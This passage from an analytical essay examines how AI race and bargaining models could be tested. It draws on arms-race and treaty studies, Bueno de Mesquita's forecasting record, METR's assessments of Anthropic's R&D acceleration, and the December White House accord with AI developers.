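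How researchers count cases can also decide the result. Michael Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers. War followed 23 of the 28 that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted the world wars as many separate disputes. Paul Diehl (1983) merged linked disputes and measured military build-ups differently. He found that war followed only about a quarter of the disputes with a mutual build-up, and that most of the wars had no such build-up before them. Neither study measured how much safety the states gave up, which is the main subject of AI race models.

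Studies of treaties face a different difficulty, because states choose which ones to join. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply because treaties require little that they wouldn't have done anyway. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) found some support for this in the early years of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. The cuts that countries made in the late 1980s were consistent with what each would have done voluntarily. Their finding fits Barrett's argument that a treaty attracts many members mainly when it achieves little.

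The later history of the Montreal Protocol fits the theory of clubs better. The treaty restricted trade with non-members, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined, far more than the two to four parties that models without penalties allow. But substitutes for the chemicals it controlled also became cheap, so the case doesn't show how much the trade restrictions contributed.

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, 2016) found that joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the fact that states with little interest in such weapons were more likely to join. Treaties can therefore change what states do as well as formalise what they already intended, at least when inspectors and powerful members support them.

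### A bargaining model with a forecasting record

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has made more forecasts with a multi-party bargaining model than almost anyone else. (He is not Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*.) Experts estimate three numbers for each party: the outcome it wants, how much influence it has, and how much it cares about the issue (salience). The model then simulates rounds in which the parties press each other to change position.

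Suppose four parties are negotiating how long developers must test a model before release.

| Party | Months it wants | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| B | 2 | 80 | 0.5 | 40 |
| C | 6 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |
| D | 12 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 |

A natural starting point is the weighted median, the position with no more than half of the total weight on either side. Here it is 2 months, but it would be 6 months if the experts had put A's salience at 0.3 instead of 0.9. The experts' estimates therefore determine much of the forecast before any bargaining begins.

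In *The New Nostradamus*, a magazine profile, former CIA analyst Stanley Feder said that the agency had tested the model on scores of issues before the outcomes were known and found it 90 per cent accurate. He told Science News in *Mathematical Fortune-Telling* that he had used the model well over a thousand times, and that whenever its forecasts differed from the experts', the model was right. This is impressive, since those experts often supplied its inputs.

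However, a score of 90 per cent is hard to interpret unless we know how hard the questions were. If a simple rule would have got 80 per cent right, a forecaster with a true accuracy of 90 per cent would need about 110 questions to have a four-in-five chance of showing that it was better than the rule. Many of the CIA's questions are still secret, so outsiders can't calculate what a simple rule would have scored.

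European Union decisions allow a fairer comparison because researchers have published the parties' positions and the outcomes. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson and colleagues compared a range of models on 162 disputed issues. A weighted average of the parties' positions did at least as well as most of the elaborate models, including one that followed Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's approach. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita reported that the next version of his model beat its competitors in most tests on EU data. But one critical variable varied in only nine of the cases, and the tests were not forecasts because the EU had already made the decisions.

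Others have found the model hard to check. James Scholz, Gregory Calbert and Glen Smith (2011) had to reconstruct parts of it for *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* because the published descriptions were incomplete. In an online debate that year, Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock argued that forecasters who rely on one big idea do worse than those who combine many. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (2011) replied in *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* that his theory of how leaders keep power had pointed to an uprising in Egypt without requiring detailed knowledge of the country. A single success is weak evidence for a method unless its failures are also recorded.

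His record is a reason to take bargaining models seriously for questions like the next round of US–China talks, where experts can name the parties and place their positions on a scale. It offers little support for models of a race to superintelligence, because there are no earlier cases to learn from.

### What developers' behaviour could test now

Race models predict choices that companies are already making. The most useful figure would be the share of computing power that goes to capability research, because Gan's model predicts how it changes when rivals slow down or a common rule applies. Companies don't publish this share regularly. Release dates are public, so a researcher could check whether companies shorten their tests after a rival's release. But companies may release AI models around the same time because they all received new chips or want to be ready for the same customers.

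Events that hit only one company are better evidence. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models for some weeks. A researcher could compare how quickly other companies released models before, during and after the suspension. If they slowed down, that would fit theoretical models in which companies race less when one has a clear lead. If they sped up, they may have been trying to win Anthropic's customers while they could. The suspension was short, though, and rivals may have feared that the government would restrict them next.

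In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secret racing is easier when public AI models lag far behind internal ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) shows that outsiders can sometimes measure this gap. Between March and June, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Much remains hidden even after a close look at one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on an 11-week review of internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

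Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress, and that the acceleration is clear only with the internal models included. A race model tested only on public releases could therefore pass or fail because the data were incomplete.

METR's readers can't fully check its conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing it as confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, and race models would predict it, since a company in a close race has the most to lose by revealing its methods. The data that would best test these models are therefore among the hardest to obtain.

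Redaction can also change how a finding reads. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of its report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

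Even with full data on how fast a company is progressing, an evaluator would also need to know the company's choices to tell whether it was racing or pacing itself. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that Amodei called for the industry to slow down while METR was carrying out its assessment. But speed depends on both how much research a company does and how productive that research is. In Gan's model, halving the computing power used for research cuts speed by only 29 per cent. If AI assistance made research 2.8 times as productive, a company that had halved that computing power would still appear to be moving twice as fast.

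The next test of Gan's model is the White House accord, which the model predicts won't slow the signatories down. On 3 December, the six companies agreed with the administration to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

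If all six companies meet these deadlines, that will show compliance but provide little evidence about pacing. Hiring an auditor costs a frontier developer almost nothing, and Downs and colleagues found the same problem with many treaties. A better test would compare changes at the signatories with changes at developers that didn't sign. Suppose an evaluator found that the research share had fallen from 50 to 45 per cent at the signatories and from 40 to 38 per cent at the others. The accord's estimated effect would be a reduction of 3 percentage points, provided both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. That is a strong assumption, because most of the non-signatories are Chinese and face different chip supplies.

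Such a comparison needs a baseline from before the auditors start work. An evaluator could protect company secrets by publishing only whether each company's research share had risen or fallen since September. Modellers could publish their predictions before the January deadline, including how large a fall would persuade them they were wrong.
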